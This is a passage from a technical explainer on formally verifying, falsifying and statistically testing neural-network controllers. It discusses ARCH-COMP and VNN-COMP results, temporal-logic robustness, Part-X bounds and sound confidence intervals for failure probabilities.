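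CORA's proof for the pole on a cart has a similar restriction. The controller must hold the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's position within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth. CORA's developers could prove this only after shrinking each side of the starting box to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the bounds looser.

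No tool settled the pole or the docking spacecraft for the full starting set, which left 2 of the 23 instances unresolved. If instances that a tool's developers left out also count as unresolved, the totals were 2 for CROWN-Reach, 3 for CORA and 8 for JuliaReach. Four of JuliaReach's 8 were collision avoidance cases with the worst-case pilot.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's round, which used the same benchmarks and hardware. The four returning tools gave the same verdicts in both years, so no open instance was settled in 2026. A fifth tool, NNV from Vanderbilt University, took part only in 2025. The main improvement in 2026 was speed. After its developers reworked their Taylor model software, JuliaReach needed 66 seconds instead of 232 for the hardest oscillating cart and 14 minutes instead of 40 for the less robust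 double pendulum.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a small spacecraft manoeuvres near another one. Its controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and acts once a second for 40 seconds. The specification is a speed limit that gets stricter as the craft comes closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance, where n = 0.001027.

CORA ran on the problem for 95 seconds and returned "unknown". Its simulated runs looked stable, but its developers report that the reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full starting set either, although its simulations also suggested that the controller was correct. It did prove the property when each of the two starting velocities was between −0.14 and 0.14 m/s, instead of between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. This halves two of the four starting ranges, so the proof covers a quarter of the starting set.

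Docking is the only benchmark in the competition with a nonlinear specification. The organisers, Sasaki and colleagues, say this keeps it unsolved, even though its motion and controller are fairly simple. Their explanation differs from the wrapping effect, which an exploding set beside stable simulations would suggest. Checking a flat limit, such as a maximum altitude, only requires finding the farthest point of a set in one direction. The docking limit is curved and ties all four state variables together, so checking it usually requires another approximation.

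The starting conditions also leave very little room for error. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 m, so the closest start is 99 m away, with both at 70. The speed limit there is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 99 = 0.403. The highest starting speed is 0.396, with both velocities at 0.28. The margin is 0.007, less than 2% of the limit, so a bound that overestimates the speed by 2% at the start fails. In JuliaReach's smaller set, the starting speed is at most 0.198, which is within the limit at any distance, and the margin at 99 m is nearly 30 times as large. The smaller set is therefore easier for two reasons, and the proof doesn't show which mattered more.

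The specification's speed limit cannot explain why the reachable set explodes, because the set depends only on the motion, the controller and the starting states. The equations of motion are linear, which zonotope-like sets handle well, so much of the growth probably comes from bounding the network over a wide range of states and feeding the result back 40 times. If so, a better way of checking the curved limit would not be enough on its own.

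Nobody has found a violation in the docking benchmark, so both "unknown" verdicts may be false alarms, unless the simulations missed a rare failure.

### The same controller, different verdicts

JuliaReach failed to prove that the quadrotor settles at its target altitude, but its "unknown" was a false alarm, because two other tools proved that it does. The starting box allows each of three positions and three velocities to be up to 0.4 from zero. JuliaReach found a proof only when its developers reduced this limit to 0.004, which makes the box a trillion times smaller by volume. CORA verified the full box in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also verified it, but first had to cut it into 1,024 pieces, with eight slices along each position and two along one of the velocities. This took 3,466 seconds, about a hundred times as long as CORA took.

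CORA's apparent advantage in precision did not hold on the less robust double pendulum, where it returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. The other two tools proved the property by splitting the starting box. CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took 14 minutes.

The results differ partly because the tools represent sets differently. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the motion and other bounds for the network. The results also depend on the developers' choices. CORA's team tuned its settings to balance precision against computing time, and on the navigation task they let the tool split the starting set repeatedly for almost seven minutes. CORA might have verified the pendulum too with more splitting, but the published results don't show whether it would have.

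A false alarm therefore depends on the tool and its computing budget as well as on the controller. An engineer who had only JuliaReach's result for the quadrotor, or only CORA's for the pendulum, might have redesigned a controller that already met its specification. Trying a second tool would have taken between half a minute and an hour of computing time. If the second tool is sound, its proof overrides the first tool's "unknown".

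An "unknown" result in a safety case therefore means little unless the engineers also report which tool they used, how finely they split the starting set and when they stopped. A proof also means little unless they report the starting set itself. JuliaReach's proof for the tiny quadrotor box is valid, but it doesn't cover a quadrotor that starts 10 cm from the centre.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

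Developers can also make proofs easier by changing the controller. The navigation benchmark is designed to measure this effect. A robot starts near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle for six seconds, and must end inside a goal square. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to what happens in individual states. For the second, they replaced each training state with a small set of states around it and adjusted the weights according to the whole set. Training on sets favours a network whose actions vary little within each set, which keeps the bounds narrow from one control step to the next.

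CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds, the latter only by repeated splitting. CROWN-Reach cut the starting box into 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach and immrax proved the specification for the robust controller only, as NNV had done in 2025.

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers meet the specification, including the one without the special training. On this task, the training made CORA's proof about 180 times faster and allowed more tools to find a proof. This helps developers who plan to write a safety case, because each change to the network requires a new proof.

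Calling a controller "robust" or "less robust" does not establish whether it meets its specification. In the double pendulum benchmark, all three tools in the table falsified the more robust controller, and two verified the less robust one. The organisers set a stricter specification for the more robust controller. All four state variables must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, although they can start as high as 1.3. The limits for the less robust controller are −1.7 and 2.

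Training for provability can also reduce ordinary performance. Ladner and colleagues' report on the July 2026 neural network verification competition gives figures for six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, meaning that no change to the pixels up to a set size alters the label. One network design classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly when trained against changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range, but only 57.2% when trained against changes of up to 8/255.

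Even these networks were often expensive to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. The rate was highest for a wider version of the first network:

| Network, trained for changes up to 2/255 | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
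| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The verifier proved the wider network robust on 60.3% of the images and the other network on 66.0%. The networks may also be robust on some of the images for which the verifier ran out of time, so the true shares could be as high as 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the other. Because these ranges overlap, the figures do not show which network is more robust. The wider network is harder to verify, since the verifier ran out of time on a larger share of its images.

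### Larger networks, checked in a single pass

The verifiers' competition involves checking a single pass through a network, with no machine or feedback loop, so tools can attempt far larger networks. The largest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which the 2026 round included again. Its inclusion shows only that someone proposed verification problems for it, and some of those problems allow only one pixel to change.

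Results from 2026 suggest that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark used networks that generate images of a car ahead and then estimate its distance. These networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances. Another benchmark used image classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. The best tool settled 160 of its 200 instances, although the proposers had already removed instances that a simple bound could prove.

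Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 instances in the main track. The table shows the four that solved the most instances and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that its developer entered as a baseline.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 6% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 8% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 21% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 22% |
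| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 54% |

Vibecheck came second overall, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes bounds by linear relaxation without splitting the problem into cases (branch and bound). It falsified 85% as many instances as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many. Some of that gap may come from benchmarks on which it produced no results, but the results suggest that a fairly simple search finds most of the violations that the best tools find, while most of the proofs need branch and bound.

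The shares without an answer are for the problems chosen for the competition, and an engineer with a particular network could do much better or worse. One old benchmark uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that output turning instructions for aircraft to avoid collisions. When researchers first verified these networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. At the other extreme, the developer of the provably robust image classifiers selected 60 instances to include many slow ones, and the best tool settled 38 of them.

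Some questions about controllers also fit into a single pass. In a benchmark called cersyve, each network combines a controller, the machine's equations of motion and a safety certificate, which is a second trained network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things:

1. Every marked state satisfies the safety constraint.
2. From every marked state, the machine's next state is also a marked one.

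If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, because the second condition applies again at every step. The software only has to bound one step, so no surplus builds up over time. The hard part is finding a certificate that works. Three tools settled all 12 instances, which have two to six state variables, proving six certificates and refuting the other six. A refuted certificate does not show that the controller is unsafe, since another certificate might work.

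## Searching for failures with falsification tools

A falsification tool needs only a simulator of the system. It picks an input, runs the simulator, measures how close the run came to breaking the specification, and uses that measurement to pick the next input. It doesn't need the system's equations or its network's weights, which a verifier needs to compute a guaranteed bound. Engineers can therefore use it on systems for which nobody can compute a useful bound.

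### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers first write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. The usual choice is signal temporal logic. One standard test problem is a model of a car with an automatic transmission. Its simplest requirement, AT1, is that the speed v stays under 120 for the first 20 seconds:

□[0,20] (v < 120)

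The box means "at every moment in this interval". A diamond, ◇, means "at some moment in this interval".

The tool then computes a robustness value for each run, which says how far the run is from violating the requirement. At a single moment, the robustness of v < 120 is 120 − v. Over the whole interval the worst moment counts:

ρ = the minimum of 120 − v(t) for t from 0 to 20

A run that peaks at 95 has a robustness of 25, and one that peaks at 112 has a robustness of 8. A run that peaks at 121.5 has a robustness of −1.5, and the negative sign means the run violates AT1.

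Longer formulas combine such values by fixed rules:

- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's value.
- "A and B" takes the smaller value, and "always" takes the smallest over time.
- "A or B" takes the larger value, and "eventually" takes the largest over time.
- "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B).

Some formulas give a search little to go on. In another standard problem five cars follow one another, and the inputs control only the first. Requirement CC4 concerns the gap between the last two:

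□[0,65] ◇[0,30] □[0,5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8)

CC4 requires that, at every moment of the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 begins within the next 30 seconds. To violate it, the cars must go 35 seconds without keeping that gap for five seconds in a row. The "eventually" operator takes the largest value in each window, so the robustness depends on the best stretch there. If a search breaks the gap in every stretch except the best one, the robustness does not improve.

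Differences in units cause another difficulty. Requirement AT6a says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car reaches 37. The robustness is the larger of 3,400 − 3,000 = 400 and 35 − 37 = −2, which is 400. The car has exceeded 35, but the robustness reflects only the engine speed. Developers of these tools call this the scale problem.

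### Driving the number below zero

An optimiser needs a finite list of numbers to adjust. If the car's throttle and brake each stay constant for five seconds at a time, 20 seconds of driving can be described by four throttle values and four brake values. The tool simulates the car with one choice of these eight numbers, computes the robustness, and stops if it is negative, which indicates a violation. Otherwise the optimiser proposes another choice, and the process repeats until the tool finds a violation or reaches its simulation limit.

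Suppose a throttle of 60 with no braking gives a robustness of 25, a throttle of 80 gives 8, and full throttle gives −1.5. The optimiser only has to keep increasing the throttle. In most systems, though, the robustness has many separate low points, and a search that only moves to lower values gets stuck at a low point that is still above zero.

S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox, offers several optimisers for this search. One is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input, but less often as the search goes on. Ernst (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, also describes the toolbox's Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, which can use Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the robustness values found so far, then simulates the input for which the model predicts the largest improvement. The extra computation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

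*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes a configuration of Breach, another Matlab toolbox, that first tries up to 64 corners of the input space, where every value is at its minimum or maximum. It then adds evenly spread points, up to a total of 100, and starts a local search from the most promising ones. If Breach regularly finds a violation in under 100 simulations, the corners or the evenly spread points were probably enough to find it.

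Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the lowest robustness. Researchers developed it to test collision avoidance systems for aircraft. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that controls the environment and chooses a disturbance at each step. The agent's reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. For example, the hangar drone might hit the beams either after one gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or after three successive gusts that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The single gust contributes −9.2 to the reward and the three gusts contribute −6.9 in total, so the search favors the three gusts, which together have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Engineers need to know the operating distribution to compute these rewards, but not to search for low robustness.

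Some tools use reachable sets to guide the search. FReaK fits a simple model to simulation data, uses CORA to compute that model's reachable set, picks the least robust run inside it, and tries that run on the real simulator. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses guaranteed bounds to discard groups of control decisions that cannot lead to a violation, so that the falsifier searches only the rest. The paper reports speeding up the search by as much as 98% in tests on a water tank and a car engine. Even a bound so loose that it would give "unknown" for the whole system is useful here if it rules out violations in part of the input space.

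### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools. Most of the searches involve chance, so each tool had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The report also lists results for uniform random sampling, which picks inputs without using the robustness value.

The competition has a free input format, in which each team decides how to describe the input signals, and a fixed format, in which the organisers prescribe the description. CRLFal, FlexiFal and GLLMPro ran only the fixed format, and the free-format table repeats the fixed-format figures for CRLFal and FlexiFal. FalCAuN ran only the free format. The Ψ-TaLiRo results are from 2025.

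The following table covers the fixed format. Each cell gives the number of trials, out of ten, that found a violation, followed by the mean number of simulations in those trials.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT53: third gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| CC2: the last gap reaches 15 at least once every 30 s | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (4.2) | 0 | 10 (1.1) |
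| CC5: a nested condition on two gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |
| CCx: all four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 s | 6 (397) | 3 (47) | 10 (40) | 10 (102) | No result |
| AT1: speed stays under 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| CC4: the last gap regularly stays at 8 or more | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | No result |

On AT53, random sampling usually finds a violation in its first or second simulation, so a high success rate on this requirement is very weak evidence of a tool's ability. Both ATheNA and CRLFal needed more simulations than random sampling did.

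Random sampling found no violations of AT1 or CC4 in 15,000 simulations each. AT1 shows how random sampling can miss a simple failure. The violation seems to need high throttle and little braking for most of the 20 seconds, and a person who knows how a throttle works would try full throttle first. But if each of the four throttle values had to be in the top fifth of its range and each of the four brake values in the bottom fifth, only one random input in 390,625 would qualify.

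GLLMPro in effect did the same by sending the requirement, the signal names and the results so far to a language model, GPT-5, which proposes inputs. On AT1, the first input it simulated violated the requirement in all ten trials. Such common knowledge helps less on CC5, because the organisers made up the car-following requirements to see how complicated formulas affect the search. GLLMPro found a violation there in only seven of ten trials, while random sampling found one in all ten.

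CRLFal trains a neural network to build the input piece by piece, and rewards the network for the parts of a run that contribute to a violation. Its eight successes on CC4 are more impressive than ForeSee's eight because its developers allowed it only 100 simulations per trial. But they did not enter it for every model in the competition.

ForeSee handles the scale problem by working on one part of the formula at a time. It did well on CC4 but failed to falsify CC2 in any of ten trials, although random sampling did so after 12 simulations on average. An engineer who used only ForeSee could have missed a fault that a few random runs would have exposed.

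Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. Each tool relies on a guess about where failures lie, such as at extreme inputs, near inputs that earlier gave low values, or at inputs a language model suggests, and no guess suits every system. The teams also tuned their tools to known benchmarks. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a scoring function for each requirement. FlexiFal's developers chose settings by trial and error, aiming for the fewest simulations that still succeeded. An engineer with a new system does not know where the failure is, or whether there is one, so the success rates probably overstate how well the tuned tools would do.

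### Checking the counterexamples

A claimed counterexample is easy to check, because anyone with the model can run the input again. The organisers began these checks in 2021, when Ernst and colleagues found configuration errors and discrepancies between computations. Ernst reports that the 2022 checks found teams using different versions of a model. In 2026 the checker tested whether each input was within its permitted range, whether the run violated the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agreed with the verdict.

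FalCAuN reported violations of CC4 in all ten trials in the free format, but the checker did not confirm them. FalCAuN samples the signals only at fixed intervals, every five seconds for the cars. If a requirement says that something must eventually happen, FalCAuN can report a violation even though the event happened between samples. An assessor who accepted the reported figures would have ranked FalCAuN first on CC4.

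The checker can also reject a valid counterexample. One engine requirement allows only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO, which searches a fast approximation of the model before trying the real one, found violations at angles just under that limit. The angles were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the results file, so the checker rejected them as out of range. In Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, the checker rejected several violations in a model of a levitating magnet that the organisers then confirmed by hand. The checker's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the cause.

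### Part-X and its bounds

Most falsification tools report nothing useful when they find no violation. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, regard this as a major obstacle to using them in certification. Their algorithm, Part-X, estimates the share of the input space that violates the specification:

1. It simulates some inputs and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness values. This is a statistical model that predicts the value at every untested input and says how uncertain the prediction is.
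2. It simulates more inputs where the model expects low values.
3. If the predictions for a region are above zero even after allowing for uncertainty, it labels the region satisfying. If they are all below zero, it labels the region violating.
4. It cuts undecided regions in two and repeats the process, and it keeps sampling labelled regions in case a label is wrong.
5. At the end it adds up the volume in which the model predicts violations and divides it by the total volume.

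The method worked well on a simplified F-16 fighter with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The only inputs were three starting angles, and the robustness value was the lowest altitude in feet. Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times for each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. From 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the violating share at 0.0687%, with 95% bounds of 0.0671% and 0.0702%, and random sampling gave 0.0679%. From 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found violations in 4 of the 50 runs, while random sampling found none. From 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found no violations, but its upper bound was still about nine in a million, so it could have missed a failure.

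Part-X was the only entry in the competition with such bounds. The 2026 report reprints figures from 2022, with up to 2,000 simulations per trial, and does not analyse them in depth. Random sampling offers a rough check. We can estimate the share of inputs that cause violations by dividing the number of violations it found by the number of simulations it ran, counting 1,500 simulations for each failed trial. The comparison assumes that both methods drew from the same fixed input format.

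| Requirement, fixed format | Part-X trials with a violation | Part-X 95% bounds | Share implied by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT54 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 7.7% | 2.1% |
| AT1 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | None found |
| CC4 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | None found |
| CCx | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| AT52 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| AT6b | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% | 0.2% |

On CC4, Part-X found no violation and reported an upper bound of zero, but CRLFal and ForeSee found violations. Part-X gave the same result on AFC33, a requirement on an engine's air-fuel mixture, although another tool found a violation with its first simulation in every trial.

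A very small violating region can produce such a bound. If one input in 100,000 violates CC4, ten trials of 2,000 simulations, spread evenly over the input space, would have about an 82% chance of all missing the region. Each statistical model would then be based only on positive values and might well predict no violations anywhere. Pedrielli and colleagues computed their F-16 bounds from the spread between repeated runs. If the competition entry did the same, ten estimates of zero would give an upper bound of zero, because they have no spread. Such a bound measures how closely the runs agree, which they can do even if they all missed the same region.

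This explanation does not work for CCx. Part-X found violations in all ten trials in the fixed format and nine of ten in the free format, yet both upper bounds are zero. Rounding cannot explain the zeros, because the report gives bounds in scientific notation, some as small as 0.000027. The violating region is not especially small either, since random sampling hit it in six of ten trials. The conflict is worse on AT52, where 2,000 random simulations would include about 27 violations if 1.3% of inputs violate the requirement.

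The statistical model is the more likely cause. The F-16 problem had three inputs, whereas the fixed format for the cars has 40, because the throttle and the brake can each change every five seconds for 100 seconds. Part-X begins with only 20 simulations. With so many dimensions, one violating input provides little information about the rest of the space, so the model may predict violations only in a tiny area around that input. Part-X measures the violating volume by evaluating the model at scattered points, all of which can miss that area.

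Part-X can also overestimate how often violations occur. For AT6b, which is AT6a with a speed limit of 50 over eight seconds, Part-X gives a lower bound of 3.4%. If that were right, random sampling would need at most about 30 simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 472. An uncertain model may again be the cause, if Part-X counts inputs as violations when it merely cannot rule them out.

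Part-X's theory assumes that the Gaussian process fits the robustness values well, and the competition figures suggest that it often did not. An engineer who wants to cite a Part-X bound in a safety case should therefore first compare it with a confidence bound from plain random sampling, which needs no such model. Even an accurate Part-X bound would apply to the share of possible inputs that cause failure, counting every input equally. That share equals the failure probability only if every input is equally common in real use.

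### What a search settles

A confirmed counterexample proves the violation and helps engineers fix it, since they can replay the run, look for the cause and test the fix on the same input. The counterexample doesn't show how often the failure would happen, and a low robustness value does not mean the failure is more likely. The AT1 violation, for example, may matter a great deal for a sports car but hardly at all for a delivery van that never leaves the city.

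The size of the violation matters when engineers apply the result to the real system. When the F-16 started at 2,338.4 feet, the lowest value Part-X found was −0.04, which puts the aircraft half an inch below the ground. Small errors in the model or in the simulator's arithmetic could reverse that result. When it started at 2,300 feet, the lowest value was −38, which is much harder to attribute to such errors.

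Even several tools together can miss a violation. In 2026 none of them broke the requirement that a steam condenser hold its pressure between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. FReaK, which did not enter that year, had broken it in all ten trials a year earlier, after 45 simulations on average in the free format. A reader who saw only the 2026 report might therefore wrongly take the condenser to be safe. FReaK had also broken CC4 in every trial in both formats.

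The lowest robustness value from an unsuccessful search gives some idea of the margin. From 2,400 feet, no simulated F-16 came closer to the ground than 61 feet, while from 2,338.5 feet one cleared it by less than an inch. The 61-foot margin is reassuring if robustness changes gradually from one input to the next. If robustness can drop suddenly, for instance where the controller switches to another manoeuvre, the search may have come close to an input that causes a failure without any sign of it.

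No tool found a violation in one synthetic model, SB2, in 2025 or 2026. The requirement may hold for every input, or there may be a violation that none of these tools is good at finding.

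## Statistical model checking: what a number of test runs can show

Statistical model checking draws each test run at random from the operating distribution, checks it against the specification and records a pass or a failure. Falsification, by contrast, searches for dangerous inputs. In statistical model checking, the number of failures in n independent runs limits how large the failure probability p can plausibly be.

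*Statistical model checking* (Legay, Lukina and colleagues, 2019) dates the field from 2002. At the time, most researchers used numerical methods on a complete model to calculate the probability that a system satisfies a property. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, object that these methods scale poorly as the number of states grows and suit only restricted classes of systems. They combine simulation with hypothesis testing instead. Their approach only requires a system that can run, and many computers can share the runs.

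According to Legay and Delahaye's *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), the method's main drawback is that high accuracy takes a very large number of runs. Each run must also end in a definite verdict, so the specification normally needs a time limit. In *On statistical model checking of stochastic systems* (2005), Sen, Viswanathan and Agha developed a method for requirements without a time limit, but Legay and Delahaye describe it as extremely slow.

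In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues see statistical guarantees as the realistic goal for systems that contain neural networks. Engineers can hope that a conventional program has no faults, but failures in neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network seems unlikely. The goal is then to limit the chance of failure on a random demand, a measure that the safety standard IEC 61508 already uses.

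### What clean runs support

Suppose the hangar drone fails each flight with probability p, independently of the others. It passes n flights in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that its failure probability is below p, engineers need a series so long that a drone with failure probability p or more would rarely get through it. If α is the largest acceptable chance of that, then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

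The confidence level is 1 − α, so α is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

| Claim | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. At 95% confidence, n clean runs therefore support a failure probability below about 3/n (the rule of three). Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more runs, while supporting a tenfold smaller failure probability takes ten times as many runs. Three million one-second simulations take one computer 35 days, but Holloway's control system would need three million years of operation without the catastrophic hazard to support its limit of one in a million per year.

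Engineers invalidate the calculation if they dismiss each failure as a fluke and restart the count, because any drone that can complete a flight without failing will eventually complete 2,995 in a row. Restarting is legitimate after a repair, since the repaired drone is a different system, but then the earlier flights no longer count.

Dependence between runs similarly weakens the evidence. If engineers make 3,000 flights over 30 days, and each day's wind determines whether the drone fails, they have only 30 independent observations. Thirty days without a failure support a failure probability per day below about 10%, which is a far weaker bound than 1 in 1,000.

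### Estimating the failure probability

If some runs fail, engineers may want an estimate with a margin of error. The natural estimate is p̂, the share of runs that failed. To find how far it can be from p, let X be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × (average of e^(s(X − p)))ⁿ.

The average in brackets is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is. The right-hand side is then smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this below δ, engineers need

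n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Okamoto proved this limit for yes-or-no outcomes in 1959, and Hoeffding later proved a more general version. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit requires 18,445 runs.

Hoeffding's bound needs many runs and is still useless for rare failures. If all 18,445 runs are clean, the estimated failure rate is 0 with a margin of 0.01, so the true rate could be as high as one failure in 100 flights. The rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 6,000 from the same runs. Shrinking Hoeffding's margin, ε, to 0.0001 would take 184 million runs, because the number of runs grows with 1/ε².

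Hoeffding's limit is so loose here because it has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where results vary most from one series to the next. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the observed number of failures. Its upper end is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would have a probability of δ/2. Its lower end is the value at which that many or more would have that probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01, about half of Hoeffding's number.

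The following 95% intervals are for 3,000 runs. The middle column uses the textbook formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which treats the estimate as normally distributed.

| Failures | Hoeffding | Textbook formula | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2.48% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.12% |
| 3 | 0 to 2.58% | 0 to 0.21% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 30 | 0 to 3.48% | 0.64% to 1.36% | 0.68% to 1.42% |

With zero failures, the exact upper limit is 0.12% rather than the 0.10% given by the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

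Even with the exact method, measuring rare failures takes many runs. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about 3.8 million runs, which would produce about 380 failures. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of runs needed by making failures occur more often in simulation.

### Tools that overstate their confidence

When no test run fails, the textbook formula gives an interval of 0 to 0, which is a serious error. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure. The formula's "95%" interval for 1,000 test flights of that drone therefore misses the true failure probability at least 37% of the time.

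Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, for every possible true value. They surveyed the default methods of eleven tools for statistical model checking. Of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a number of runs fixed by the user, five used a sound method. When the user instead fixes the margin of error and the tool determines when to stop, only two of ten tools did.

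Many tools in the second group recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unreliable because the width depends on the results so far. With the textbook formula, an early series that happens to contain no failures gives a narrow interval around a wrong value, and the tool stops before later runs can correct it. The exact binomial interval is sound for a fixed number of runs but loses its guarantee under this stopping rule, which was the default in the widely used tool UPPAAL SMC.

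To see how much this matters in practice, Budde and colleagues tested several methods on 44 benchmark problems, repeating each analysis up to 5,000 times at a stated confidence of 95%. These problems concern averages, such as the number of messages a protocol sends, but tools often use the same formulas for probabilities.

| Method | Problems significantly below 95% | Lowest share of correct intervals |
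|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula, 1,000 runs | 10 of 44 | 90.8% |
| Student's t, 1,000 runs | 9 of 44 | 90.2% |
| Textbook formula, stop when narrow | 16 of 44 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding, 1,000 runs | 0 of 44 | 100% |

A safety case that cites the third method could therefore have a 28% chance of error instead of the stated 5%. Hoeffding's method is safe but slow. When it had to reach a set margin, it exceeded the ten-minute limit on 39 of the 44 problems. For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the exact binomial interval, with the number of runs calculated in advance.

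Estimates of an average can also be misleading when the average depends on rare outcomes. In a small model where one such outcome occurs about once in 1,000 runs, the textbook confidence interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs never included that outcome. If engineers do not know the largest possible value, no number of runs can give an upper limit on the average, since an extremely rare outcome could be extremely large. A claim about average damage per flight therefore needs a separate argument about the worst possible damage, while a claim about failure probability does not, because each run counts as 0 or 1.

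### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Extending a test after a failure gives the drone a second chance to pass. An engineer who sees one failure in 2,995 flights might fly another 1,747 and pass the drone if there are no more failures, because a plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 flights to support the same claim. But if the drone's true failure rate is one in 1,000 flights, the extension raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

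Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the engineer look at the result after every run. The engineer first chooses an acceptable failure probability and a higher, unacceptable one, say 0.001 and 0.01. After each run, the engineer updates the ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the failure probability is 0.01, divided by their probability if it is 0.001.

- A pass multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
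- A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10.

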